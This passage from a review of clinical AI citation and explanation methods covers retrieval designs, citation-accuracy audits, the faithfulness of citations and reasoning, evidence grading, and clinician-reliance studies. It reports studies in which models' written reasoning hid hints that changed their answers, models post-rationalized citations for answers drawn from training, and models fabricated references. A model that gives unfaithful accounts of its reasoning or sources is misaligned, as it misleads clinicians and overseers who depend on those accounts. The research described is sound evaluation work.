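Retrieval made the largest difference, whether the model cited sources as it wrote or afterwards. On a set of factual claims, it raised the score for correct citations from 27% to 77% for citing during writing. The most precise method of citing during writing scored 94% on these claims but supplied only 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% and supplied 74%. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, mainly because it leaves fewer statements without a source.

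That advice does not account for a risk that their measures could not detect. A program that searches for support after a sentence is written looks for a paper that agrees with it. If the model has written that stents prevent heart attacks in stable angina, the program can attach an older paper that supports the claim and may never retrieve the newer trials that found otherwise. Searching first at least makes it possible for the model to use those trials when it writes the answer.

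| Design | Could the source have influenced the answer? | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory | Only through training | The paper doesn't exist, or the details are wrong |
| Searching, then writing | Yes, but it may not have | The search misses the best evidence, or the model cites the wrong passage |
| Writing, then searching | No | The program finds a source that agrees and overlooks those that don't |

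*C²-Cite* (2026), a paper on citation methods, describes techniques that trace a finished answer back to its sources using signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, instead of searching for sources that agree with the answer. These techniques are closer to SHAP and Grad-CAM because they are meant to identify what the model used, and they raise the same question of whether they do so faithfully.

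### Papers, guideline sections and quotations

Suppose the answer to the pneumonia question is that levofloxacin is an option for a patient with a penicillin allergy, at a reduced dose because of the kidney failure. This answer is easier to check the more precisely the citation identifies its source.

| Citation | What the clinician still has to check |
|---|---|
| A whole paper | Where the relevant passage is, whether it backs the statement, how good the study is and whether it applies to this patient |
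| A section of a guideline | Whether the section backs the statement, whether it is current and whether it covers this patient |
| A verbatim quotation | What the surrounding text adds, how good the source is and whether it applies to this patient |

A link to a 12-page paper is hard to use during a ward round. The doctor may read only the abstract, which might mention the allergy but not the dose. A guideline section is shorter, and the guideline panel has already weighed the studies. But a doctor who wants to know why the guideline recommends levofloxacin has to follow its references.

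A quotation is the quickest form of citation to check. Software can search the source for the exact words, which it can't do for a paraphrase, and the doctor can then compare the quotation with the model's statement in a few seconds. The main risk is that the quotation leaves out important context. The next sentence in the source might exclude patients on dialysis, or the quoted words might come from a paper's introduction and describe somebody else's work.

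The placement of a citation also matters. The levofloxacin sentence contains two claims, one about the allergy and one about the dose, and a single reference at the end could support only the first. Saxena and colleagues distinguish citations for documents, sentences and single claims, and citations for single claims suit medicine best because a dose can be wrong in a sentence that is otherwise right.

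### Grounds for a statement

A citation gives grounds for a statement but doesn't show how the model came to write it. Similarly, a pharmacist might recall a dose from memory, then show a doctor the formulary page that justifies it.

For treatment decisions, the evidence for a recommendation is often more useful than an account of the model's calculation, because doctors are trained to judge evidence and no comparable training exists for SHAP charts. Evidence-based medicine teaches them to ask what kind of study was done, whether its patients resembled theirs, which outcomes it measured, how large the benefit was and whether other studies agree. If the trial behind the levofloxacin advice excluded people with kidney failure, the doctor can see that it doesn't settle the dose for this patient.

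Developers also need to know whether the model used the passages it cites. They can test this by removing a cited passage, running the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model may have relied on another passage or on what it learned in training. Relying on training is harmless as long as what the model learned is correct, but when a guideline changes, the model could repeat the old advice and link to the new guideline. A clinician would have to read the guideline to catch the error, because the link itself would be genuine and recent.

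### Reasoning as an explanation

Many language models can also write out their reasoning, for instance by listing the possible diagnoses with arguments for and against each. Citations rarely provide this reasoning. A reference can show that pulmonary embolism causes breathlessness, but not why it is more likely than pneumonia in a particular patient.

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 family doctors in the Netherlands and the United States in 2025. One American doctor was interested in why one diagnosis might be more likely than another, partly because doctors tend to favour whichever comes to mind most easily. All 15 had experience with such tools, and the study recruited many of them through personal contacts or referrals, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most doctors.

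A model's written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how it reached its answer. To test this, researchers can ask a question twice, the second time with a hint. In a clinical version, the hint might be that a senior colleague suspects pulmonary embolism. If the model switches its answer to pulmonary embolism but its reasoning discusses only the patient's heart rate and oxygen level, the reasoning has left out what changed the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran tests of this kind with exam questions on two models that reason in writing before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning usually didn't mention it. Newer models have replaced both, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in today's clinical tools.

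A model's description of its own software deserves the same caution. One reader of Knapp's article asked OpenEvidence whether the criticism applied to it. The answer described a search in several stages that favours guidelines, strong studies and recent papers. The description may be accurate, but a language model generated it, and confirming it would take technical documentation or a test of the search itself.

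Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful if the doctor treats it as an argument. The doctor can judge whether a normal oxygen level makes an embolism less likely, and check the oxygen level in the chart, without knowing how the model reached its answer. The reasoning can then support the answer, as a citation can. But it can't show that nothing else influenced the answer, and without a source, the doctor has to know enough medicine to judge each step.

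### Grades for the cited papers

Few doctors have time to appraise every paper behind an answer. In July 2026, OpenEvidence introduced EvidenceGrade, which does part of this work by assigning grades from A to D. According to TechTarget, the system first checks whether a question depends on a clear claim about evidence, and excludes simple definitions and requests for summaries. It then rates each cited paper for quality, certainty and relevance. An A indicates rigorous systematic reviews, which combine the results of all suitable studies on a question. A D can mean that the evidence comes from animal or laboratory studies.

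The company based the feature on GRADE, a method that Cochrane and the World Health Organization use to assess evidence. But GRADE normally applies to a body of evidence. As Mount Sinai's *Evidence Grades* explains, evaluators assess the risk of bias in each study, then typically grade the evidence for each outcome. A single letter for each paper can't show that the same set of trials might provide strong evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but weak evidence that it prevents strokes.

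An answer's trustworthiness depends partly on the strength of its evidence. OpenEvidence (2026) went further in a press release, arguing that trustworthiness is "determined by the strength of the evidence beneath it". Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) points out that an answer can be incomplete even when the evidence behind it is sound. (Trip is a competitor with its own question-answering tool.) Even an excellent trial also doesn't support a sentence that misreports it.

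Doctors also can't tell from the grades on the cited papers whether the search missed a paper. In the stent example, a careful review of the older studies might deserve a high grade for its methods, even though newer trials had superseded its conclusion. EvidenceGrade is most helpful when a confidently worded sentence is based on a study in mice, because the doctor can see the problem without opening the paper.

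### Questions outside the doctor's specialty

Many clinicians now rely on cited answers. According to TechTarget, the JAMA study of 271 million OpenEvidence queries, published in October 2026, found that monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 in two and a half years, while the average user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5. Growth has continued since the study ended in June. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports over 42 million questions in October.

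Between 35% and 88% of these questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The share was highest in emergency medicine, and about 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics. Some of this is expected because emergency doctors treat heart attacks, broken bones and poisonings on the same shift. The researchers used a language model to classify the queries, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* notes, so the exact percentages depend on how the model sorted them.

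These figures matter because citations are less useful to readers who are less able to judge them. A cardiologist who asked about stents would notice if the answer didn't mention the ISCHEMIA trial, but a surgeon might not know the trial existed and would have little reason to suspect that a page of genuine references was one-sided. Doctors mostly used the tool to find studies and guidelines within their specialty, and information about diseases and drugs outside it.

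OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the JAMA study, and the journal's publisher licenses content to the company. These ties are a reason for caution about the study's framing, but its main finding of widespread use has some independent support. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of 1,692 physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. The JAMA study did not examine whether the answers were right or whether patients benefited.

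### General models against clinical tools

A study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found that general models gave better answers than clinical tools with medical libraries. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed.

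The researchers used 500 questions from two public tests, MedQA and HealthBench, and a panel of three AI models assessed the answers. After peer reviewers raised concerns about these tests, the researchers added 100 questions based on what physicians had asked. Three of 12 physicians rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on all three sets.

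OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its main scientific objection was that the general models had probably seen the public test questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. It also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and been refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study, since the researchers had published only some of the physicians' questions.

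Contamination is a serious objection to the results on the public tests, but a much weaker one to the results on the physicians' questions. Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the physicians' questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that physicians' overall ratings may favour general models because those models write more fluently.

A later preprint reached the opposite conclusion: physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on every measure. The company helped design the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers, so this study doesn't settle the question either.

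The systems have also changed. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, Prasad notes that the researchers tested them between autumn 2025 and February 2026, and calls the paper obsolete. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence released three new models in September 2026 and announced that another, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA. MedQA is one of the two tests the company had dismissed as contaminated three months earlier.

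The physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study rated the answers on four criteria, which didn't include the quality of the sources. A general model could therefore win the comparison and still give a doctor less to check its answers against. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he prefers OpenEvidence partly because of its references. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple facts such as drug doses, and a general model for a second opinion on difficult cases.

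## Whether the cited sources support the answers

A reference helps a doctor only if the source exists, supports the sentence that cites it and applies to the patient. Developers also want to know whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the sentence. Software can check in seconds that a paper exists, but judging whether it applies requires knowing about the patient.

### Does the source exist?

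Language models that write references from memory still invent many of them. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it without searching the web. The researchers searched four databases for each title and checked whether the identifier, such as a PubMed number, led to the same paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find, and only 14.9% were right in every detail. The five models released in 2026 fabricated a reference in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in 31.8%.

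These rates may be higher than in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had been published unnoticed, so there may have been no suitable paper for a model to name.

When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and made up the others. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Declining is the right response for a model that can't look anything up, but only one other model did it often.

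A tool that retrieves documents before answering avoids most of these inventions. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* compares answers about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, but only 5 of the 33 from ChatGPT-4o, an older general model. Of ChatGPT-4o's other references, 5 pointed to articles the reviewers couldn't find, and 21 mentioned a guideline too vaguely to trace.

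General models with web search rarely invent papers now, but they often attach the wrong identifier. In a preprint posted on medRxiv in August 2026, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports problems with 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors, or fewer than 20 references, were entirely invented. In 77% of the errors, the PubMed number was real but belonged to a different article.

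Topaz and colleagues saw the same fault in models without web search. One model paired the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. A doctor who opens such a link will notice the mismatch immediately, but someone who checks only that the link works will not. Yesil Science describes these errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but that is a different fault. A reference with the wrong number may still describe a suitable paper. Citing a real paper for a claim it doesn't support is harder to detect, because every detail of the reference can be correct.

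How often references are hallucinated also depends on the software around the model. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi) compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of references were hallucinated, depending on the system.

Most of these studies only compared references with database records. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used orthopaedic guidelines, 49.34% of the model's citations matched the PubMed record completely. The researchers call this an upper bound on reliability because they did not check whether the cited papers supported the clinical claims.

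### Does it support the statement?

In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published the first large audit of citation support in medicine. Their automated method, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into statements, downloads the cited web pages and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. They applied it to seven models and 800 medical questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

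Support rates are lower for whole answers than for individual statements because one unsupported statement makes the whole answer fail. If an answer contains four statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that all four are supported is about 66%.

Those models are now old, and finding one fact in a web page means searching a lot of text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested newer models on a harder task, in which every claim had to come with a quotation that proved it. A doctor could then check the answer without opening another document.

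The researchers used four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. They chose 74 subsections and had a language model write three questions about each, 222 in all. Each set had one factual question, one that described a patient, and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient. All fourteen models received the same guideline sections for a given question, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. The models were told to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

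The researchers then put every answer through four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences, and a language model picks out those that make a clinical claim.
2. The software checks whether each claim has a quotation.
3. It compares the quotation with the guideline, ignoring small differences such as capital letters and allowing an ellipsis in the middle.
4. A language model acting as judge sees the question, the claim and its quotations. It decides whether the quotations support every point of the claim, some points or none, or contradict it.

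Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 did almost equally well until the last step.

| Share of the model's claims | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With a verbatim quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| At least partly supported by the quotations | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| Fully supported by the quotations | 37.1% | 75.6% |
| Fully supported after a search for missing evidence in the same text | 85.1% | 92.7% |

Opus 5 made 658 claims, and 645 of them had a verbatim quotation. The quotations fully supported 244 of these claims, partly supported 399, and didn't support two at all. No quotation contradicted its claim. So the model copied accurately from the right part of the guideline, but usually didn't copy enough to support the whole claim.

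Even the best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported only 78.3% of its claims. Some small models failed at the earlier step of providing a quotation and a clearly placed citation for each claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a verbatim quotation for only 56.5% of its claims, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so a reader can't tell which claim each one is for. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, so size alone doesn't explain the results.

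The exact percentages are less certain than the gap between the models. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so 37.1% was its lowest score. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, accepted 37.8% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 76.9% of GPT-5.4's, while Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, accepted 29.6% and 64.1%. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with DeepSeek about 90% of the time.

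Real questions would probably be harder, because every question in the test came from a guideline section that contained the answer, and the models were usually given that section. The researchers call this a nearly best-case setting. They tested bare models with instructions they wrote themselves, so the results are not error rates for OpenEvidence or any other commercial tool.

### Why partial support is hard to spot

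One of Opus 5's answers recommended counselling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation from the guideline mentioned counselling, aspirin, the dose and pre-eclampsia, but not the 12-week start.

A doctor who compares the claim with the quotation will see the same drug, dose and disease in both, and may well stop checking there. An irrelevant quotation is easy to spot, but to notice a missing detail, the doctor has to break the claim into parts and look for each one in the quotation. The missing part often determines what the doctor does. In one example, another model, GLM-5.2, gave dose ranges for two statins but quoted only a statement that these statins were preferred for patients at high risk.

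Long sentences make this worse because they contain more details to support. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. Opus 5 fully supported 59.3% of its claims under 25 words but only 28.1% of the long ones. Length is only part of the explanation, since GPT-5.4 did better at every length and still supported 72.1% of its long claims.

Most of the missing details were in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for the evidence Opus 5 had left out, and it found a passage for 316 of the 345 claims it tried. This suggests that Opus 5 rarely made the details up. Adding these 316 claims to the 244 that already had full support gives the 85.1% in the table. That figure may be somewhat too high because, although the software confirmed that each new passage was verbatim, no separate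 judge confirmed that it supplied the missing evidence.

That finding is reassuring about the answers, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. A doctor who looks up ten missing details and finds them all in the guideline has good reason to stop checking. The doctor might then miss one of the 40 claims in which Opus 5 made a recommendation sound stronger than it did in the quotation, for example by changing "should" to "must". The search for missing evidence didn't cover overstated claims like these.

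Counting contradictions misses almost all the cases in which a source fails to support a claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about rare diseases. Its developers had GPT-4.1 check 200 claims against the abstracts cited for them, and only 1.0% of the abstracts explicitly contradicted the claim. The main judge found that none of Opus 5's quotations contradicted its claims either, but most still fell short of supporting them. A supplier that advertises a low contradiction rate has therefore not shown that its citations support its answers.

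### Did the model rely on it?

A source can fully support a sentence without having influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the source, the source supports the statement, and the source helped cause the model to write it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to support the answer.

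A faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical, so the researchers used a test to tell them apart. In a clinical version of that test, a model might write that levofloxacin is an option for a pneumonia patient with a penicillin allergy, and cite a treatment guideline. It was also given a passage about pneumonia vaccines, which it did not use. A researcher adds the words "levofloxacin is an option" to the end of the vaccine passage and asks the question again. The guideline is still there and still supports the answer, so a model that relied on it should cite it again. If the model now cites the vaccine passage, it probably chose the citation by matching words.

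Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They used general questions with answers in Wikipedia. The planted text was usually a few words long, such as "Emperor penguin". When the researchers planted it in a relevant passage that the model had not cited before, the model cited that passage 57% of the time. The rate was 55% for passages that the model had already cited for something else, and 12% for random passages. These percentages cover only cases where the model repeated its original statement.

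The test had no control, so it couldn't show how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with one and calculated:

effect of planting = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

The second rate is zero by design for relevant passages that the model had ignored, because removing the planted words restores the original question and passages, and the researchers had set the model to give the same answer every time. On one set of questions, the model cited the planted passage for 52 of 371 claims, or 14.0%. It did so for 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on two other sets based on Wikipedia, but for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

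The control made the most difference for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. Without planting, these passages appeared among the citations 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. The rate of 79% to 90% after planting therefore doesn't by itself show widespread post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% comes from passages of this kind, so it may partly measure citations that the model would have given anyway.

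The fall from 57% to about 14% doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Command R+. They also counted every claim, including those the model didn't repeat, and looked only at the citation attached to the claim. In both studies, a few copied words could draw a citation away from a source that supports the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. Khan and Bhuyan could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points, and they gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them run their own searches. Still, the result makes sense, because an agent that gives the right answer with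 the wrong citation earns the full reward.

The results of both studies could have a less troubling explanation. After the claim is planted, the vaccine passage does contain the words "levofloxacin is an option", so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to cite a passage containing the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check by hand how often it applied. Neither study used medical questions or the models in today's clinical tools.

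A more direct test is to change the information in the cited source. If a developer alters the dose in a guideline passage and the model still gives the original dose while citing that passage, the passage can't have determined the dose. Wallat and colleagues propose that a faithful citation must pass this test, among other requirements, but their experiment didn't include it.

The planting results also give reason to doubt that citations support the answers. A model that chooses citations by matching words could cite a passage that mentions levofloxacin and pneumonia but recommends a different drug.

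### Does it fit this patient?

An answer can be wrong for the patient even when its citation passes every check so far. Suppose a guideline gives the usual levofloxacin dose for pneumonia as 750 mg once a day, and a tool recommends that dose and quotes the guideline word for word. The source exists, the quotation fully supports the sentence, and the model may well have relied on it, but the patient has failing kidneys and needs less of the drug.

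The quotation doesn't show the mistake, because the adjustment for kidney failure is in another part of the guideline. A judge that compares the claim only with the quotation would approve the claim. Zhang and colleagues also note that a fully supported claim may still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe, for instance because the source is outdated.

Their test does detect claims that apply a recommendation to more people than the quotation covers, such as extending advice for patients with diabetes to everyone. The judge found this to be the main fault in only 9 of Opus 5's claims and 9 of GPT-5.4's. These low numbers are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. A third of the questions described a single patient, who had to fall clearly within the scope of one guideline section. Real patients often have several conditions at once, and the guideline for one may not consider the others.

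To test properly whether a cited guideline fits the patient, researchers would need questions to which the closest guideline doesn't quite apply, and specialists who know the right answers. A good tool should respond that its sources don't cover the patient. Zhang and colleagues told the models to do this when the guideline sections contained no answer, but they wrote every question to have an answer in those sections.

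Until such tests exist, the doctor has to compare the patient with the people in the source. A citation makes this much easier if it states which patients the recommendation covers and excludes. For the patient with pneumonia, the most useful quotation may be the one about kidney function, even if the answer's main sentence can be supported without it.

### Checking each fact separately

The aspirin sentence states the drug, the dose, the starting week and the purpose. If a tool had to find evidence for each one, the lack of evidence for the starting week would be obvious.

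Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version of this by changing one instruction, asking for a passage that supported every point of the claim instead of a short verbatim passage. The share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Part of the gain for Opus 5 may be due to chance, because it had scored about 43% in the two repeats with the original instruction.

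The change had few drawbacks. Quotations became about a quarter longer on average, and most models still attached accurate ones to nearly all their claims. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini, which already had trouble quoting accurately. Its share of fully supported claims fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because fewer of its claims had a verbatim quotation.

A tool could also search for the missing evidence before it shows the answer. In the same study, this search found a passage for 87% to 98% of the incomplete claims examined, depending on which model wrote them. The tool could then add the passage to the citation, and delete or flag any detail it found no evidence for.

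Searching for sources after the answer is finished usually risks finding only those that support it. The risk is smaller here because the search covers only the sections that the model had already read, so it can't add a supporting paper from elsewhere. But it also can't make up for a poor initial search.

Splitting a sentence into facts can create errors. "Aspirin reduces the risk" and "the patient is pregnant" may each have a source even though no source shows that aspirin reduces the risk in pregnancy. The judge therefore needs to see the whole claim as well as its parts.

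### Verifying references automatically

Wrong author names are the easiest citation error to prevent. Topaz and colleagues suggest that the model should only choose the paper, and that the software should retrieve its complete record from the database and print the title, authors and link.

A program can check a reference that a model has already written by looking up its identifier and comparing the title it finds with the title in the reference. This simple check would catch the orthodontics paper without a language model. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* puts a PubMed lookup at under 10 seconds. Checking a reference that gives only an author and a year takes a person two to five minutes, including the time to see whether the paper supports the claim.

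Shin and colleagues tested a more flexible method called chain-of-verification, in which a language model breaks the checking into separate questions and answers each one before reaching a verdict. They tried it on 270 references that experts had already assessed. According to Yesil Science, it detected 60 of the 62 problematic references, including every fabrication and every reference with another paper's identifier. It wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good references, a specificity of 98.6%.

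These are strong results, but all the references came from cardiology, and nearly a quarter of them were faulty. When errors are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If only 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, the same method would catch about 19 and wrongly flag about 14 good ones. An editor could easily check these 33 or so flagged references by hand, but a doctor on a ward round could not, so the developer would have to run the method and resolve the flags before showing the answer.

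## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A doctor may ignore a bar chart that accurately reflects the model, or accept a wrong answer because it cites a real source. To measure how an explanation affects decisions, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers and record what they decide with and without it.

### Accuracy, reliance and trust

Average accuracy reveals little about how clinicians use advice. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 cases right, and the AI gets 85 right. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 10, and both are wrong in 5. Only the 35 cases where one is right and the other is wrong show whether the doctor can tell good advice from bad.

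Two rates summarise those cases. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, take them from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

adoption rate = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right

resistance rate = correct first answers kept / all cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

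The technical names are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. With perfectly appropriate reliance, both would be 100%. Three doctors with the same first answers could use the same advice very differently:

| | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 25 of 25 | 0 of 10 | 85% |
| Follows most of it | 20 of 25 | 5 of 10 | 85% |
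| Follows cautiously | 15 of 25 | 10 of 10 | 85% |

All three doctors improve from 70% to 85%, so readers of a study that reported only that figure could not tell them apart, even though the first doctor abandoned ten correct diagnoses and the third abandoned none. A doctor with perfect judgement would reach 95%.

To calculate these rates, researchers need each clinician's answer before the advice appears. They can also randomly assign clinicians to groups and compare the groups' accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. Either way, a study of explanations must show some clinicians the AI's output without an explanation, so that researchers can tell whether the explanation or the output itself changed clinicians' minds.

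Users can trust a tool more and be more satisfied with it while their decisions stay the same or get worse. In the audit of eight SHAP versions by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the charts raised people's confidence without measurably improving their accuracy.

### How often studies measure decisions

Most user studies of AI explanations in healthcare don't measure decisions. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 82 user studies of explanations from working AI models. Only 23 of these studies (28%) measured how well people did the task, while about 30 measured trust, 33 understanding and 11 satisfaction. SHAP was the most common explanation method, with 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM with seven.

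Even 23 is a generous count, because the reviewers define performance as how well people do with the prediction and the explanation together, so a study could count without testing what the explanation added. Ten studies measured how far users changed their decisions or agreed with the AI, which shows how persuasive an explanation is but not whether users were right to be persuaded. Two studies covered reliance, meaning willingness to hand control to the machine. One used a rating scale, and in the other clinicians raised the subject themselves.

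The samples were small too, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues consider that too few for meaningful conclusions. Their review probably understates how much is known about reliance, because it left out studies with a simulated AI, and simulation is the easiest way for researchers to control when the advice is wrong.

Newer papers still present clinicians' trust as a result in itself. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, a paper on detecting abnormal heart rhythms, describes a survey of 12 cardiologists who read reports combining SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Nobody measured whether the cardiologists read heart tracings better with the reports.

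Researchers can also mistake a preference for a decision. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians compare the output of language models from 2025 on 315 written cases. In 84% of the cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning of a model that used tools, such as a literature search, and showed what it had done. The physicians also ranked three models' final answers, and the researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, and they never made a decision of their own that the AI could have changed.

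### SHAP charts and acceptance

The most informative experiment on SHAP, reported in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), measured clinicians' acceptance of advice from software. In it, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery made decisions about written cases, saw the software's advice and then decided again. Each participant saw six cases with each of three forms of advice: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the forms between participants.

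They measured how far each doctor moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (software's advice − first decision)

If a surgeon planned to order two units of blood, the software recommended six, and the surgeon settled on four, the weight of advice would be 2/4, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the surgeon ignored the recommendation, and 1 means the surgeon accepted it fully.

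On average, the doctors moved about half the way toward the AI's advice with the result alone, about 60% of the way with SHAP, and almost three-quarters of the way with SHAP and the clinical interpretation. Explanations made the most difference to faculty members, the most senior group, who went from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with both. Doctors in surgical departments hardly responded to SHAP (0.48 without it and 0.50 with it), and adding the clinical interpretation made no statistically significant difference. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose along with acceptance.

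None of this shows whether the decisions were better. A surgeon who moved from two units to four would have a weight of advice of 0.5 whether the right order was six units or two, but the move would improve the order only in the first case. A more persuasive explanation can also raise average accuracy without helping anyone spot errors. In the example of the 100 cases, a doctor who became 20 percentage points more likely to accept any advice would gain five correct answers and lose two.

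In a smaller comparison, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians generally rated SHAP the most understandable and useful of three ways to explain predictions about who needs to go to hospital. They went along with the AI 86% of the time on average, which the researchers see as a sign of possible over-reliance. Whether 86% is too high depends on how often the AI was right when it and the clinician disagreed.

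*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of clinicians using AI explanations. An expert group convened by the MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, reviewed the results. Trust and diagnostic accuracy both rose on average when clinicians saw explanations of single predictions, but some clinicians over-relied on the AI's suggestions.

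### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

The best-known experiment on heatmaps, published by Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023, tested whether they keep a bad model from misleading clinicians. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from an ordinary model and others from deliberately biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

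Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

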